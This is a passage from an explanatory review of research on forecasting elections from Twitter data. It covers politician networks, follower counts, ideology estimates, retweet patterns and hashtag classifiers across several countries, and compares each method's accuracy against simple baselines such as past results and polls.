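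The baseline in the table is also modest, with no polls and no measure of how the district usually votes in presidential elections. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that better forecasting models existed and say they wanted to study the role of the network and the language. They call their model a proof of concept.

Livne's team recorded the network before the polls opened and discarded tweets from election day onward, but they needed the election results to fit their model. It is therefore an after-the-fact fit, though a more careful one than most because of the held-out groups. The team did not try the model on a second election. Huberty's algorithm also passed a test on held-out races in 2010, but it lost its advantage in 2012.

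### Sweden's two elections in 2014

Sweden voted for the European Parliament in May 2014 and for its own parliament in September. Voters choose mainly between party lists, so forecasters try to predict each party's share of the vote. A 2015 study of both elections by Dokoohaki and colleagues used data on about 130,000 Twitter users. Far fewer politicians were on Twitter, so most of these users presumably only took part in conversations with or about them.

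Dokoohaki's team scored politicians' accounts with a link-prediction algorithm, which estimates what accounts will connect next. Platforms use such algorithms to suggest whom to follow. A common method is a random walk like the one behind PageRank, but with two alternating steps. The walk goes from an account back to one of its followers, chosen at random, and then forward to one of the accounts that follower follows. The more often the walk visits an account, the higher its score. The team treated a high score as a sign of popularity and compared the scores with the election results.

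If the followers' choices overlap enough to connect the whole network, the walk visits each account in exact proportion to its number of followers, so the algorithm produces the same ranking as in-degree.

In *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, a review of 106 studies, Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) report correlations between the scores and the results of 0.79 for the European election in May and 0.65 for the national election in September, and call both relatively poor. In a linear fit, the scores account for 62 percent of the variation in the May results and 42 percent in September, so the method did noticeably worse in the more important election.

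The review lists no baseline for the Swedish study, but the official results provide one. Across the eight parties that sat in the Swedish parliament, the correlation between the 2010 and 2014 vote shares is about 0.94. The comparison is rough because a correlation depends on which parties or politicians are included, but using the 2010 shares as the forecast gave a much higher correlation than 0.65 without any Twitter data.

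The largest change between the two elections was the rise of the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, from 5.7 to 12.9 percent of the vote. A new signal would have been most useful for predicting this rise, but a single correlation for all parties does not show whether the network picked it up. It may not have, because the other parties refused to cooperate with the Sweden Democrats, and politicians who avoid a party in parliament may also avoid linking to it. The party could have been marginal in the network even as its vote doubled.

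Dokoohaki and colleagues did not publish numerical predictions ahead of either vote, so their result belongs with the after-the-fact fits.

### Predicting a winner from the network's shape alone

*What network topology can tell in election prediction* (2018) goes further and uses only the network. Its algorithm predicts which of several competitors will win from the relationships among individuals and the competitors. The main advantage claimed for it is that nobody has to collect voting intentions or clean data. The paper includes a proof that the algorithm converges, which means that its calculations settle on an answer, though that answer could still be wrong. The abstract mentions an extensive experiment but gives no election, platform or accuracy figure, so there is no sign that the algorithm has correctly predicted a real vote, either in advance or retrospectively.

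Such methods assume that people influence each other's votes. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities, Echo Chambers and Multiple Parties* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022) studies models in which people start with a preference and may change it after hearing from their friends. If opinions spread this way, the shape of the network helps decide the outcome. But these models link voters who can persuade each other, whereas almost everyone in a network of politicians has already decided how to vote, usually for themselves.

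Some pollsters ask respondents how their friends will vote, which lets one interview cover several people. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) examines how this method is affected by polarization, where people are mostly connected to others on their own side. Polarization can make these polls less accurate than ordinary ones. Politicians' networks are highly polarized in this sense, since most links stay within a party.

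### Why central politicians might win anyway

Party size alone can produce a correlation between centrality and votes. If politicians follow one in ten of their party colleagues, a party with 10 accounts has about 9 internal links and a party with 20 accounts has about 38. Doubling the accounts roughly quadruples the links and doubles the average in-degree, even though nobody has become more popular. In Sweden a large party has more members of parliament, longer lists of serious candidates and more staff to run accounts because it won many votes last time. The network then reproduces the previous result with some noise, which could easily generate a correlation of 0.65.

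*Characterizing and modeling an electoral campaign in the context of Twitter* (2013), a study of Spain's 2011 general election, supports this reading. It examined which politicians mentioned and retweeted each other, and found that retweets in particular stayed within parties. To explain the pattern, it proposes a model in which accounts that already have many links attract more, and the affinity between two politicians depends only on their parties. The model includes neither voters nor opinions about the candidates' merits. If such a process can make some politicians central, then centrality is weak evidence that the public likes them.

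An established party has also had more years to collect links, and its veterans will have more than equally talented newcomers. Journalists write more about large parties and incumbents, and people follow the names they read about. *Going viral?* (2017), a comparison of Swedish parties on Twitter and Facebook in the 2014 campaigns, found that the larger parties received the most attention even though they were not always the most active. These advantages help explain why network scores are correlated with votes, but they also mean that a forecaster could get much the same information from the size of the parties.

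Many politicians are missing from the network. According to Nulty and colleagues (2016), only about 18 percent of the candidates for the European Parliament in 2014 had Twitter accounts. The rest had no score, and their absence reflected their age, country or campaign budget more than their chances. Missing candidates matter less for predicting a party's total in a party-list system, provided that the politicians who tweet represent each party about equally well. In single-seat races, like most of those in the US study, a candidate without an account can still win.

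The influence explanation would be more convincing if centrality predicted the winner among similar candidates, such as two Republican challengers in districts with similar voting histories and polls. Livne and colleagues came closest to testing this by controlling for incumbency and party, and found a predictive gain of a few points. A stricter test would record the network months before the vote, when fellow politicians have not yet seen the final polls and cannot follow the candidates who are ahead.

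## Followers and retweets in the US elections of 2016 and 2020

Networks of politicians leave out voters, so other researchers use the follower graph to study ordinary users. They treat each person's choice of politicians to follow as a sign of political leaning. This covers millions of people instead of a few hundred candidates, and it gives heavy posters no more weight than anyone else. But while some people follow a politician out of support, others do so to keep up with the news, to argue, or because the politician is famous.

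### Counting each candidate's followers

Yu Wang and Jiebo Luo of the University of Rochester began tracking the US presidential candidates on Twitter in September 2015. Their program recorded each major candidate's number of followers every ten minutes. *Gender Politics in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2016), one paper from the project, describes a series that runs until October 19, 2016, about three weeks before the vote. On certain dates the researchers also saved the followers' account numbers (IDs). The IDs matter because the total can stay steady even when many followers join and leave.

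Another paper, *To Follow or Not to Follow* (2016), used 12,968 of the ten-minute readings and all 2,113 tweets that Donald Trump posted between mid-September and late December 2015. According to the University of Rochester's account of the project, Trump's following grew faster the more he tweeted, even after poor debate performances and controversies such as his proposal to ban Muslim immigration. If a candidate's follower count rises because he posts more, it at least partly measures attention.

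Wang, Zhang and Luo (2017), in *When Follow is Just One Click Away*, worked with a complete list of followers. Between April 1 and 7, 2016, they collected the IDs of everyone who followed at least one of 16 candidates, including several who had already left the race. The list has 15,455,122 people. (The university's account gives 5 million, which looks like a dropped digit.)

These people made about 22 million follows, since many followed several candidates. To avoid counting anyone more than once, the researchers gave each person a total weight of one and divided it equally among the candidates that person followed:

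weight of a person = 1 ÷ number of candidates the person follows

share of a candidate = sum of the weights of the candidate's followers ÷ number of people in the data

Someone who follows two candidates therefore counts one half for each, which favors candidates whose followers follow no other candidate. Suppose three people follow only candidate A, one follows A and B, and one follows A, B and C. A has five of the eight follows, or 62.5 percent. After weighting, A has 3 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 3.83 of the five people, or 77 percent, while B falls from 25 to 17 percent and C from 12.5 to 7.

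In April 2016 those candidates were Trump, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. About 72 percent of Trump's followers and 75 percent of Clinton's followed no other candidate, compared with 11 percent of those of Ted Cruz, Trump's main remaining rival. Wang and colleagues report that weighting raised the three leaders' joint share from 68.7 to 80.1 percent. The individual weighted shares in this table are estimates based on their data on how many candidates each candidate's followers followed.

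| Candidate | Followers | Share before weighting (%) | Share after weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,386,778 | 33.6 | about 39 |
| Clinton | 5,855,286 | 26.6 | about 32 |
| Sanders | 1,859,856 | 8.5 | about 9 |

The weighting lowers Trump's share of his and Clinton's combined followers only slightly, from 56 percent to about 55 percent. In November he won the presidency with 48.9 percent of the two-party vote, about 6 points less than his weighted follower share. The follower share therefore predicted the right president, but it also put Trump ahead in the popular vote, which Clinton won.

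The primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidate, were a harder test, and follower shares predicted the results poorly. Clinton had 76 percent of her and Sanders's combined followers, or about 78 percent after weighting, but won only about 56 percent of their combined votes. Among Republicans, Carly Fiorina had withdrawn in February but had about the same weighted share as Cruz, who finished second. Ben Carson had also withdrawn, but his share was well above Cruz's. Followers accumulate over years and seldom leave when a campaign ends, so follower counts partly measure how long a person has been famous.

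Luo told the University of Rochester that the researchers "chose not to make any predictions", though they were not surprised that Trump won. The university also notes that tweets are hard to place geographically, which limits their use in the swing states that decide presidential elections. Anyone who now treats Trump's lead in followers as a prediction is fitting the data to a known result.

Wang and colleagues address the common objection that a follow is a weak sign of support. They point out that following another candidate takes only a click, yet most people followed just one or two, and 92 percent followed candidates from only one party. This suggests that people choose whom to follow with some care. But the 92 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 80 percent of the people in the data followed a single candidate and so could not have followed both parties. Among the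 rest, roughly two in five followed candidates from both parties.

The correlation of −0.51 between following Clinton and following Trump has a similar problem. Everyone in the data follows at least one candidate, so a person who does not follow Clinton must follow someone else, most often Trump. The correlation would be negative even if people's choices had nothing to do with politics.

Because journalists tended to follow more candidates, the weighting sensibly counts each of their follows for less. It still counts a person who follows only Trump to mock him as a full Trump supporter, and it does not correct for fake accounts that follow a single candidate.

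### Follower counts in Ireland and Delhi

Ireland's general election of February 26, 2016 provides real votes for testing the weighting. For a student thesis at the University of Ioannina, *Election Analysis and Prediction of Election Results with Twitter*, Tsintzou (2016) collected the followers of the four most popular parties. The left-wing party Sinn Féin came third, although on election day it had 44,970 followers, more than twice as many as either Fine Gael or Fianna Fáil, the two parties that had dominated Irish politics for decades.

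Tsintzou also counted the followers the parties shared, after removing inactive and very popular accounts. In the largest of the resulting networks, with 71,688 followers, 81 percent of Sinn Féin's followers followed none of the other three parties, compared with 36 percent of Fine Gael's. The last column below shows the result of applying the Rochester weighting to these overlaps.

| Party | Share of the four-party vote (%) | Follower share (%) | Follower share after weighting (%) |
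|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Gael | 36.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Fianna Fáil | 34.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| Sinn Féin | 19.7 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Labour | 9.4 | 25.0 | 24.8 |

The raw follower shares have a mean absolute error of 17.3 points, and weighting raises it to 20.7. Giving each party a quarter of the vote would have had a mean error of only about 10.5 points, as would repeating the 2011 result, even though support for Fine Gael and Labour had collapsed since then. Exclusive followers are presumably more committed, but a party with a committed Twitter following can still lose to parties whose voters are older and rarely go online.

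Tsintzou suggests this explanation for Sinn Féin and a different one for Labour. Labour fell from second place with 19.5 percent of the vote in 2011 to 6.6 percent in 2016, and people who stopped voting for it may not have unfollowed it. If so, the stability that makes follows attractive to forecasters is also a weakness, because the count still includes former supporters.

The thesis also tried PageRank and two other algorithms on the network of followers, their followers and the accounts they followed. One of these, HITS, rates an account by who follows it and rates followers by whom they follow. Averaging this rating over each party's followers gave a mean absolute error of 4.9 points. This error is less impressive than it looks because it was the lowest of 55 network forecasts, all compared with a known result. Most of the other measures put Sinn Féin first. Tsintzou concluded that the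 network alone could not predict the election.

Results from India look more favorable at first. *A Bi-Level Assessment of Twitter in Predicting the Results of an Election* (Singh, Iyengar and colleagues, 2022) examines the February 2020 election for Delhi's state assembly. The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which governed Delhi, won 62 of the 70 seats. The BJP, India's governing party, won the other eight, and the Congress party won none. The researchers found Twitter accounts for 101 of the three parties' 203 candidates. Winning candidates had more followers on average than losing ones, a statistically significant difference. AAP candidates received more replies per tweet than candidates of the other two parties.

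The BJP led on most of the other Twitter measures. More tweets named it than any other party, both among all tweets and among those naming only one party. It had the largest share of positive words in every period tested except the last three days, when Congress led. The BJP's Delhi account also had more followers than the AAP's. Counting candidates' followers would have predicted the winner and counting parties' followers would not, but forecasters had no obvious way to know before the vote which count to trust.

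The candidates' follower counts may also add little to what was already known. Almost all the winners belonged to the AAP, so comparing winners with losers is nearly the same as comparing the AAP with its rivals. The AAP had won 67 of the 70 seats at the previous election in 2015, and many of its candidates were sitting members with years of publicity. Predicting an AAP win in every seat, without any Twitter data, would have been right 89 percent of the time. A more informative test would compare candidates of the same party to see whether those with more followers did better than their districts' past votes suggested.

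Singh and colleagues also trained a program to tell from the words of a tweet whether its author went on to win. It scored about 88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of winners' tweets the program finds with the share of its picks that are correct. That score probably overstates how well the method would forecast. The researchers repeated some winners' tweets to match the number of losers' tweets before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of one tweet could end up in both. The program could also do well just by recognizing the AAP's slogans, since an AAP candidate usually won.

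### Estimating a user's ideology from follows

Follower counts show only how many people follow each candidate. In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015), Pablo Barberá estimated each person's position on a left-right scale from all the political accounts they followed. Golbeck and Hansen's simpler method relied on existing scores for members of Congress. Barberá's model estimates the positions of politicians and users together, so it also works in countries where nobody has scored the politicians.

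The model assumes that people prefer to follow accounts whose politics are close to their own. In symbols, the probability that user i follows political account j is

P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

Here θᵢ is the user's position and φⱼ is the account's position, so the squared term grows as the two positions move apart. The number αⱼ measures how popular the account is overall, βᵢ measures how interested the user is in politics, and γ sets how much distance matters. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

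If γ is 1 and β is 0, a user half a unit away from a little-known account (α = 0) follows it with a probability of 44 percent, and a user two units away with a probability of 1.8 percent. For a famous account (α = 2), the probabilities are 85 and 12 percent. The nearby user is thus 24 times as likely as the distant one to follow the little-known account, but only 7 times as likely to follow the famous one. In the model, following an obscure state senator is therefore much stronger evidence of a user's position than following a presidential candidate, whereas the Rochester weighting treats the two follows alike.

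Researchers see only who follows whom, so they use a computer to find the positions, popularities and levels of interest that make the pattern of follows and non-follows most plausible. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of likely positions for each user, and the range is wide for someone who follows few politicians.

Barberá estimated positions for 301,537 users in the United States and for between 49,000 and 150,000 users in each of five European countries, according to the course notes *Barbera (2015): Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*. *Chapter 10 Online Appendix*, a supplement to a methods book published by Edward Elgar, describes two of the checks on individual users. Those who called themselves conservative, moderate or liberal in their Twitter profiles fell in the expected order on the scale. Barberá also matched users in Ohio with the state's voter registration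 file, and registered Republicans were significantly more conservative on average than registered Democrats. The second check is stronger because the registration file doesn't depend on what people do on Twitter. Briatte and Gallic (2015) repeated the method on more than 1,000 French politicians, and the results agreed with existing measures of where French parties stand.

These checks give good reason to think that follows reveal political leaning. But they compare group averages, and two groups can differ on average even when many of their members fall in the same range.

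A forecaster needs several more steps to get from a position on this scale to a vote. The scale has no natural boundary between Democratic and Republican voters, not even at zero, so the forecaster would have to set one using polls or past results. AcaWiki's *Birds of the same feather tweet together*, a summary of the paper, names the unrepresentative sample as the method's main drawback. The method gives no position to people who follow no political accounts, though many of them vote.

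Differences in turnout can reverse a predicted result even when the sample is perfect. If a model correctly places 52 of 100 users on the left and 48 on the right, but 60 percent of the left and 70 percent of the right vote, the right wins by 33.6 votes to 31.2.

Ideology also changes slowly, while the outcome of a campaign depends on smaller shifts. A conservative who dislikes the Republican candidate and decides in October to stay at home will usually still follow the same accounts. Estimates like Barberá's could help a forecaster correct a sample with too many liberals, much as pollsters weight by age, but the forecaster would still need to ask people how they intend to vote.

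### Retweets and state results in 2020

Retweets reflect more recent choices than follows do, since each retweet is a new choice. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used them to study the 2020 presidential election, in which Joe Biden defeated Trump, in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*. They started with a public collection of about 1.6 billion tweet IDs, gathered by searching for candidates' names, and retrieved 542,994,806 retweets and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added) from December 2019 to February 2021.

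The researchers converted ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to a scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right). A user's score is the average rating of the outlets in that user's retweets. The researchers classified users with scores below −0.5 as left and those with scores of 0.5 or more as right. Only about 13 percent of the retweets involved a rated outlet, so most of the half billion tweets did not affect these scores.

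Users can quote a tweet to oppose it, so the researchers had a language model classify 100,000 quote tweets. About 13 percent opposed the original post. Since quote tweets were under 7 percent of the data, opposing ones made up less than 1 percent of all records. This supports reading a retweet as agreement with the post, though agreeing with a news story is not the same as supporting a candidate.

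To compare Twitter with the vote, Li and colleagues sorted users into states by the location in their profiles and divided the number of left-side users in each state by the number of right-side users. Across the 50 states, this ratio had a correlation of 0.841 with Biden's margin over Trump, so it accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the margins.

The ratio cannot serve as a vote share, because users on the left greatly outnumbered those on the right. The cut-off that best separated Biden's states from Trump's was about 2.88 left-side users for each right-side user, so a state with twice as many users on the left as on the right counts as a Trump state. This cut-off classified 46 of the 50 states correctly, or 92 percent, including all 25 that Trump won. The four errors were Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire, which Biden won.

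Those four states were worth 37 electoral votes. Biden won 306 to 232, so moving them to Trump would have produced a tie at 269. A method can classify 92 percent of states correctly and still fail to predict the winner, because the result in most states is never in doubt.

The 2016 result is a hard baseline to beat in 2020. Only five states changed sides, so repeating the 2016 winners would have been right in 45 of 50 states, one fewer than the ratio. The correlation between the two elections' state margins is about 0.99. The ratio got three of the five changes right (Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin), but with a cut-off that the researchers chose using the 2020 results. It also missed Nevada and New Hampshire, which had not changed. The polling site FiveThirtyEight favored the eventual winner in 48 states before the vote.

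The researchers also fitted a more elaborate model, based on how often each type of user retweeted each type of outlet. To limit the influence of extreme states, they kept the 40 with the least lopsided results, then dropped Connecticut and Delaware as outliers. With 38 states left and 30 possible predictors, an ordinary regression would have fitted the known results almost perfectly but predicted new ones badly. They instead used a method that discards weak predictors, and repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the states, each time testing the model on the states left out.

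In these tests the model explained about 45 percent of the variation in the margins. A model with the seven most stable predictors, fitted to all 38 states at once, explained 83 percent and picked the right winner in 47 of the 50 states. Fitting a model to known results can thus greatly overstate how well it predicts. When the researchers shuffled the results among the states 10,000 times, no shuffled version did as well in the tests as the real one, so the patterns are very unlikely to be due to chance.

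The strongest predictor was how often users on the extreme right retweeted extreme-right outlets. Republican margins were larger in states where they did so more. Other predictors are harder to explain. Republicans tended to do better where left-leaning users retweeted right-wing outlets more, but Democrats tended to do better where those users retweeted extreme-right outlets more. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate opposing views can persuade people while extreme ones repel them. That is possible, but 38 states are too few to establish it, especially when the predictors are correlated.

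Some of the data also comes from after the election and would not have been available for a forecast. The researchers combined all 15 months of data to build each state's retweeting pattern, and about 39 percent of the rated retweets date from December 2020 or later. By then the results were known, and the news was about Trump's attempts to overturn them and the attack on the Capitol.

The state comparison also depends on which users the researchers could locate from what they typed in their profile's location field, which many leave blank or fill with a joke. Li and colleagues say that this information covers only "a small subset of users" and may be wrong about where they live. Users who name their state may differ from those who don't, and in a small state a few hundred of them could shift the ratio.

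They also state that the link between retweeting and votes "remains correlational", and they leave building a predictive model to future work. States differ in age, education, religion and city size, which all affect what people read and how they vote. Retweets could therefore match the map of results without adding any information to what past elections provide. To test this, a forecaster could apply the 2020 cut-off to another election, using only tweets from before the vote, and compare the errors with those of the previous result and the polls.

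## Hashtag networks in the US presidential election of 2016

A follow or a retweet is only indirect evidence of how someone will vote, but some people announce their choice. During the 2016 campaign, many Trump supporters tweeted #MAGA ("Make America Great Again") and many Clinton supporters tweeted #ImWithHer. Alexandre Bovet, Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse of City College of New York used such tweets to train a program to recognize support for each candidate, then applied it to everyone else who tweeted about the race. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* compares the resulting daily trend with the polls.

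### From four hashtags to a stance for every user

The researchers collected tweets mentioning either candidate from June 1, 2016 to election day, November 8. They used Twitter's API, the interface through which outside programs collect its data, which returns a sample that has its own skew. They obtained 171 million English-language tweets from 11 million users, but lost 15 of the 161 days to connection errors. To remove automated messages, they kept only tweets sent from official apps, about 92 percent of the total. This rule is crude. In a check of 345 accounts, it flagged 120 as automated, but Botometer, a bot-detection program, classified only about 46 of those as bots.

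The researchers next looked for hashtags that express a preference, starting from four common ones, #maga, #imwithher, #nevertrump and #neverhillary. They then built a co-occurrence network of all the hashtags used between June 1 and September 1, linking pairs that had appeared in the same tweet. The network had 83,159 hashtags and 589,566 links.

Many of these links are meaningless, because a popular hashtag such as #trump will appear with almost any other by chance. For each pair, the researchers calculated p, the probability that chance alone would produce that many shared tweets, given how often each hashtag appears and the total number of tweets. They kept a link only if p was below one in a million. The link's strength is log(10⁻⁶/p), so a smaller p means a stronger link.

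Suppose that, out of a million tweets, 10,000 contain one hashtag and 1,000 contain another. About 10 tweets would contain both by chance. Twelve shared tweets would be unremarkable, since at least that many would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. The pair would need about 29 shared tweets to pass the test. In the real data, the main network that remained after the test had 8,299 hashtags and 26,429 links.

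The researchers then spread the labels of the four starting hashtags to neighboring hashtags. They merged pro-Clinton with anti-Trump and pro-Trump with anti-Clinton, and assigned each neighbor to the camp to which its links were stronger in total. For example, a hashtag with links of strength 5 and 3 to the Clinton camp and one of strength 6 to the Trump camp would join the Clinton camp, by 8 to 6. The researchers dropped rare hashtags and checked the rest by hand, keeping only those that refer directly to a candidate, party or slogan and express an opinion. They kept #dumptrump and #hillaryforprison but rejected #fbi and #jobs, which were linked to Trump's camp in the network, and #racist, which was linked to Clinton's. After three rounds the list stopped changing, with 239 hashtags over the whole campaign.

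The researchers measured how cleanly the camps separate by *modularity*, the fraction of co-occurrences within a camp minus the fraction expected if hashtags combined at random. The two camps had a modularity of 0.48. With two camps, at least half of random co-occurrences would fall within a camp, so the maximum is 0.5, and a value of 0.48 means that at least 98 percent of the actual co-occurrences did. Some of this separation comes from the method, which assigns each hashtag to the camp it has stronger links with and then has people remove the ambiguous ones. But an algorithm that searches for clusters without being given the camps found the same division.

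The researchers could now label tweets automatically, counting a tweet with hashtags from only one camp as an example of support for that camp. This gave them 835,808 training tweets for the period up to September 1 and 682,508 for the rest of the campaign, with equal numbers from each camp. People who label tweets by hand usually manage a few thousand. The researchers left out retweets and deleted the labeling hashtags from the training tweets, since otherwise the program would have learned only to look for those hashtags. They then fitted a logistic regression on words, pairs of words, links, emoticons and the remaining hashtags.

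The program scored an F1 of 0.81 on labeled tweets left out of the training. The researchers also labeled 500 random tweets by hand, a harder test because few of these contained an obvious slogan. The program classified 72 percent of them correctly, counting as errors the 10.6 percent that were neutral or that the researchers couldn't classify. It has no neutral category, so it must assign a journalist's factual report to one camp or the other.

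Finally, the researchers placed each user, each day, in the camp to which the program had assigned most of that user's tweets. About 4.5 percent of users were tied between the camps. Someone who tweets for Trump a hundred times in a day therefore counts as one supporter, which avoids the problem that the AfD's most active supporters caused in the German hashtag counts.

### Fitting the Twitter trend to the polls

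The researchers compared their daily figures with the national polling average of the *New York Times*, a weighted average of 270 polls. They removed undecided voters and minor candidates, so that the shares of Clinton and Trump added up to 100 percent. They also averaged the Twitter figures over the previous 13 days to smooth out daily jumps. Twitter moved far more than the polls did, so they rescaled it with the straight line that fitted best:

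Clinton's poll share = 0.185 × Clinton's Twitter share + 0.415

If 60 percent of Twitter users support Clinton, the formula gives an estimated poll share of 0.185 × 0.60 + 0.415 = 0.526, or 52.6 percent. If her Twitter share rises to 70 percent, the estimate rises by only 1.85 points, to 54.45 percent. The estimate can range only from 41.5 percent, if no users support her, to 60 percent, if all of them do.

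The formula's two constants come from the polls, so Twitter alone doesn't show how many people support Clinton, as Bovet and colleagues acknowledge. At most, it can show when her support is rising or falling. It tracked these changes well, with a correlation of 0.93 with the polls and a root-mean-square error of 0.31 points after rescaling.

The fit was best when the researchers compared Twitter with the polls ten days later. A forecaster could use only four days of this lead, because an average over the last 13 days describes the situation about six days ago. A 21-day average fit even more closely (an error of 0.23 points), but it causes a ten-day delay, which leaves no lead.

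Some of the lead may also reflect delays in the polling average rather than early changes of mind on Twitter. Pollsters need several days to interview people and publish their results, and the average still includes older polls. A forecaster who looked only at the newest polls might face a shorter delay.

The results also depend on the choice of hashtags. The researchers repeated the analysis three times, each time with a random 90 percent of the list, and the daily shares typically shifted by 2.7 points. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, which is reasonable for the raw shares. After rescaling, though, 2.7 points on Twitter becomes 0.5 points in the polls, which is small but larger than the fit's 0.31-point error. Refitting the line for each list would remove part of the difference.

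### Predicting the polls a week ahead

Bovet and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they trained the program and fitted the line using only data up to September 1, then left both unchanged until election day. The best lead was now 11 days. Smoothing with a nine-day average used up four of those days, so they could estimate the polls seven days ahead. They compared this estimate with three predictions that used only the polls.

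| Method | Typical error, seven days ahead (points) |
|---|---|
| Time-series model of the polls | 0.33 |
| Twitter, calibrated once | 0.40 |
| Average level of the polls | 0.83 |
| Straight line through the last three weeks of polls | 1.19 |

Extending the last three weeks' trend in a straight line is a weak baseline because it misses every turning point. The time-series model, ARIMA, predicts the next change in the polls from their recent changes and its own recent errors, and it was slightly more accurate than the Twitter method. *Measuring and Understanding Opinion Trends in Twitter*, the same team's short summary of the research, compares the Twitter method only with the straight line, so the method looks better there than in the full table.

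The researchers defend the Twitter method by pointing out that the time-series model received new polls throughout the test, while the Twitter estimate used none after September 1. The relationship between Twitter and the polls held for more than two months, through three televised debates, which is evidence that the trend contains information about opinion. The method would be most useful where polls are rare. The United States had plenty of polls in 2016, so the important question is whether adding Twitter data to the time-series model would have reduced its error below 0.33. The paper does not include a combined model.

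All four errors measure the distance from the polling average, not from the election result. In a 2017 preprint of the paper, the researchers wrote that they "do not attempt to predict the outcome". If polls typically share an error of about 2 points, predicting their average a few tenths of a point more accurately would make little difference to a forecast of the vote.

They also fitted simpler Twitter measures to the same polls. Counting the users who mentioned each candidate matched the polls poorly, as did adding the tone of the tweets or counting users of the four starting hashtags. These measures mostly put Clinton below 50 percent, while the polls had her ahead. A program trained on tweets with only the four starting hashtags did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 and an error of 0.40 points. Training it on the full list from the hashtag network improved the correlation to 0.94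 (given elsewhere in the paper as 0.93) and the error to 0.31 points. Most of the improvement over counting mentions therefore came from classifying each user's stance, and the network improved the fit slightly further.

### Who was ahead on Twitter

The same tweets can show either candidate ahead.

| What the researchers counted | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with hashtags from one camp only | 3.0 million | 9.6 million |
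| Users who posted those tweets | 393,829 | 538,720 |
| Average share of each day's users | 55% | 40% |
| Share of all users from June to November | 64% | 28% |

A forecaster who counted only people who declared their choice with a hashtag, less than a tenth of the 11 million users, would have put Trump well ahead. When the program classified everyone, Clinton led. Her lead was larger over the whole period than in the daily average, because the daily average counts someone who tweets on fifty days fifty times and the whole-period figure counts each user once. Trump's supporters tweeted more, averaging 3.9 tweets a day against 2.6 for Clinton's. He led among users with at least 67 tweets in the data and, on most days, in the network's densely connected core of about 22,000 users a day who replied to and retweeted one another.

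Clinton won 51.1 percent of the two-party vote, but her share of classified users was about 58 percent in the daily average and 70 percent over the whole period. Neither count could have forecast the vote without calibration. The whole-period count was less accurate, although its method of counting each person exactly once seems fairer.

The daily trend also depends on which supporters tweet that day. The number of Clinton supporters tweeting each day varied about twice as much as the number of Trump supporters. Her share was high mainly on days when many of her supporters tweeted, such as during the party conventions and the debates. Trump's share tended to be slightly lower on days when more of his supporters tweeted, because the same events prompted even more of Clinton's supporters to tweet. On October 28, the FBI director told Congress about newly found emails that might be linked to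 the investigation of Clinton. Trump's share then rose, mostly because fewer of Clinton's supporters tweeted.

A change in the trend therefore doesn't have to mean that anyone changed their mind. Bovet and colleagues conclude that it mainly measures the reactions of Clinton's supporters, which makes the match with the polls harder to interpret. Enthusiasm on Twitter may follow real changes in opinion. But people discouraged by bad news may also be less willing to answer pollsters, so that the polls and Twitter moved together while voting intentions stayed the same. In the 2017 preprint, the researchers called the difference in activity a warning that the polls might not represent the electorate.

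Clinton led the national vote but lost the Electoral College, which awards its votes mostly state by state. Bovet and colleagues thought it unlikely that Twitter alone could predict the Electoral College result, because its users don't represent the electorate. A state forecast would also need the users' locations and a calibration for each state. A new signal would be most useful in states with few polls, but those states would have little data for calibrating it.

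### Hashtags in Italy and France

Italian researchers had already tried to forecast a vote using hashtags that appear together. In December 2013, Italy's center-left Democratic Party held a primary to choose its leader. Matteo Renzi won with 67.6 percent, ahead of Gianni Cuperlo (18.2) and Giuseppe Civati (14.2). In *Electoral Predictions with Twitter*, Coletto, Lucchese and colleagues predicted each candidate's share region by region, using 95,627 tweets from the days before the vote that they could assign to one of Italy's 20 regions.

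One method gives each hashtag a probability for each candidate, based on how often the two appear together in tweets. If 70 percent of the tweets with a hashtag also contain #renzi, that hashtag scores 0.7 for Renzi. The method then assigns each tweet to the candidate with the highest total score across its hashtags. The table compares this method with simpler counts.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Regions with all three in the right order (%) |
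|---|---|---|
| Tweets mentioning each candidate | 8.2 | 35 |
| Users mentioning each candidate | 9.4 | 45 |
| Users, divided equally among the candidates they mention | 6.2 | 35 |
| Tweets classified by the 100 most common hashtags | 10.6 | 30 |
| Tweets classified by the candidates' own hashtags only | 6.4 | 34 |
| Divided users, with a correction for each candidate | 5.4 | 75 |

*Twitter for election forecasts* (Coletto, Lucchese and colleagues, 2015) divided the 1,000 most common hashtags into three groups, one for each candidate, according to which candidate they appeared with most often. Using this wider set of hashtags raised the typical error from 10.2 points for a simple tweet count to 12.5. A different version by the same team was also less accurate than a tweet count.

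One likely reason the hashtags helped in the United States but not in this primary is that Renzi, Cuperlo and Civati belonged to the same party, so their supporters used many of the same hashtags. Bovet's team also started from slogans that express support or opposition, required strong evidence for each link and removed ambiguous hashtags by hand. The Italian method started from the candidates' names, which indicate attention rather than support.

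The correction in the last row multiplies each candidate's share by a fixed number: 1.02 for Renzi, 1.24 for Cuperlo and 0.70 for Civati. The researchers learned these numbers from the actual votes in 16 regions and tested them on the other four, repeating this until they had tested every region. They acknowledge that a forecaster cannot do this before an election, and suggest using earlier elections or the first round of a two-round vote instead. Their comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to predict the votes in the other four regions by averaging those in the 16, without using tweets.

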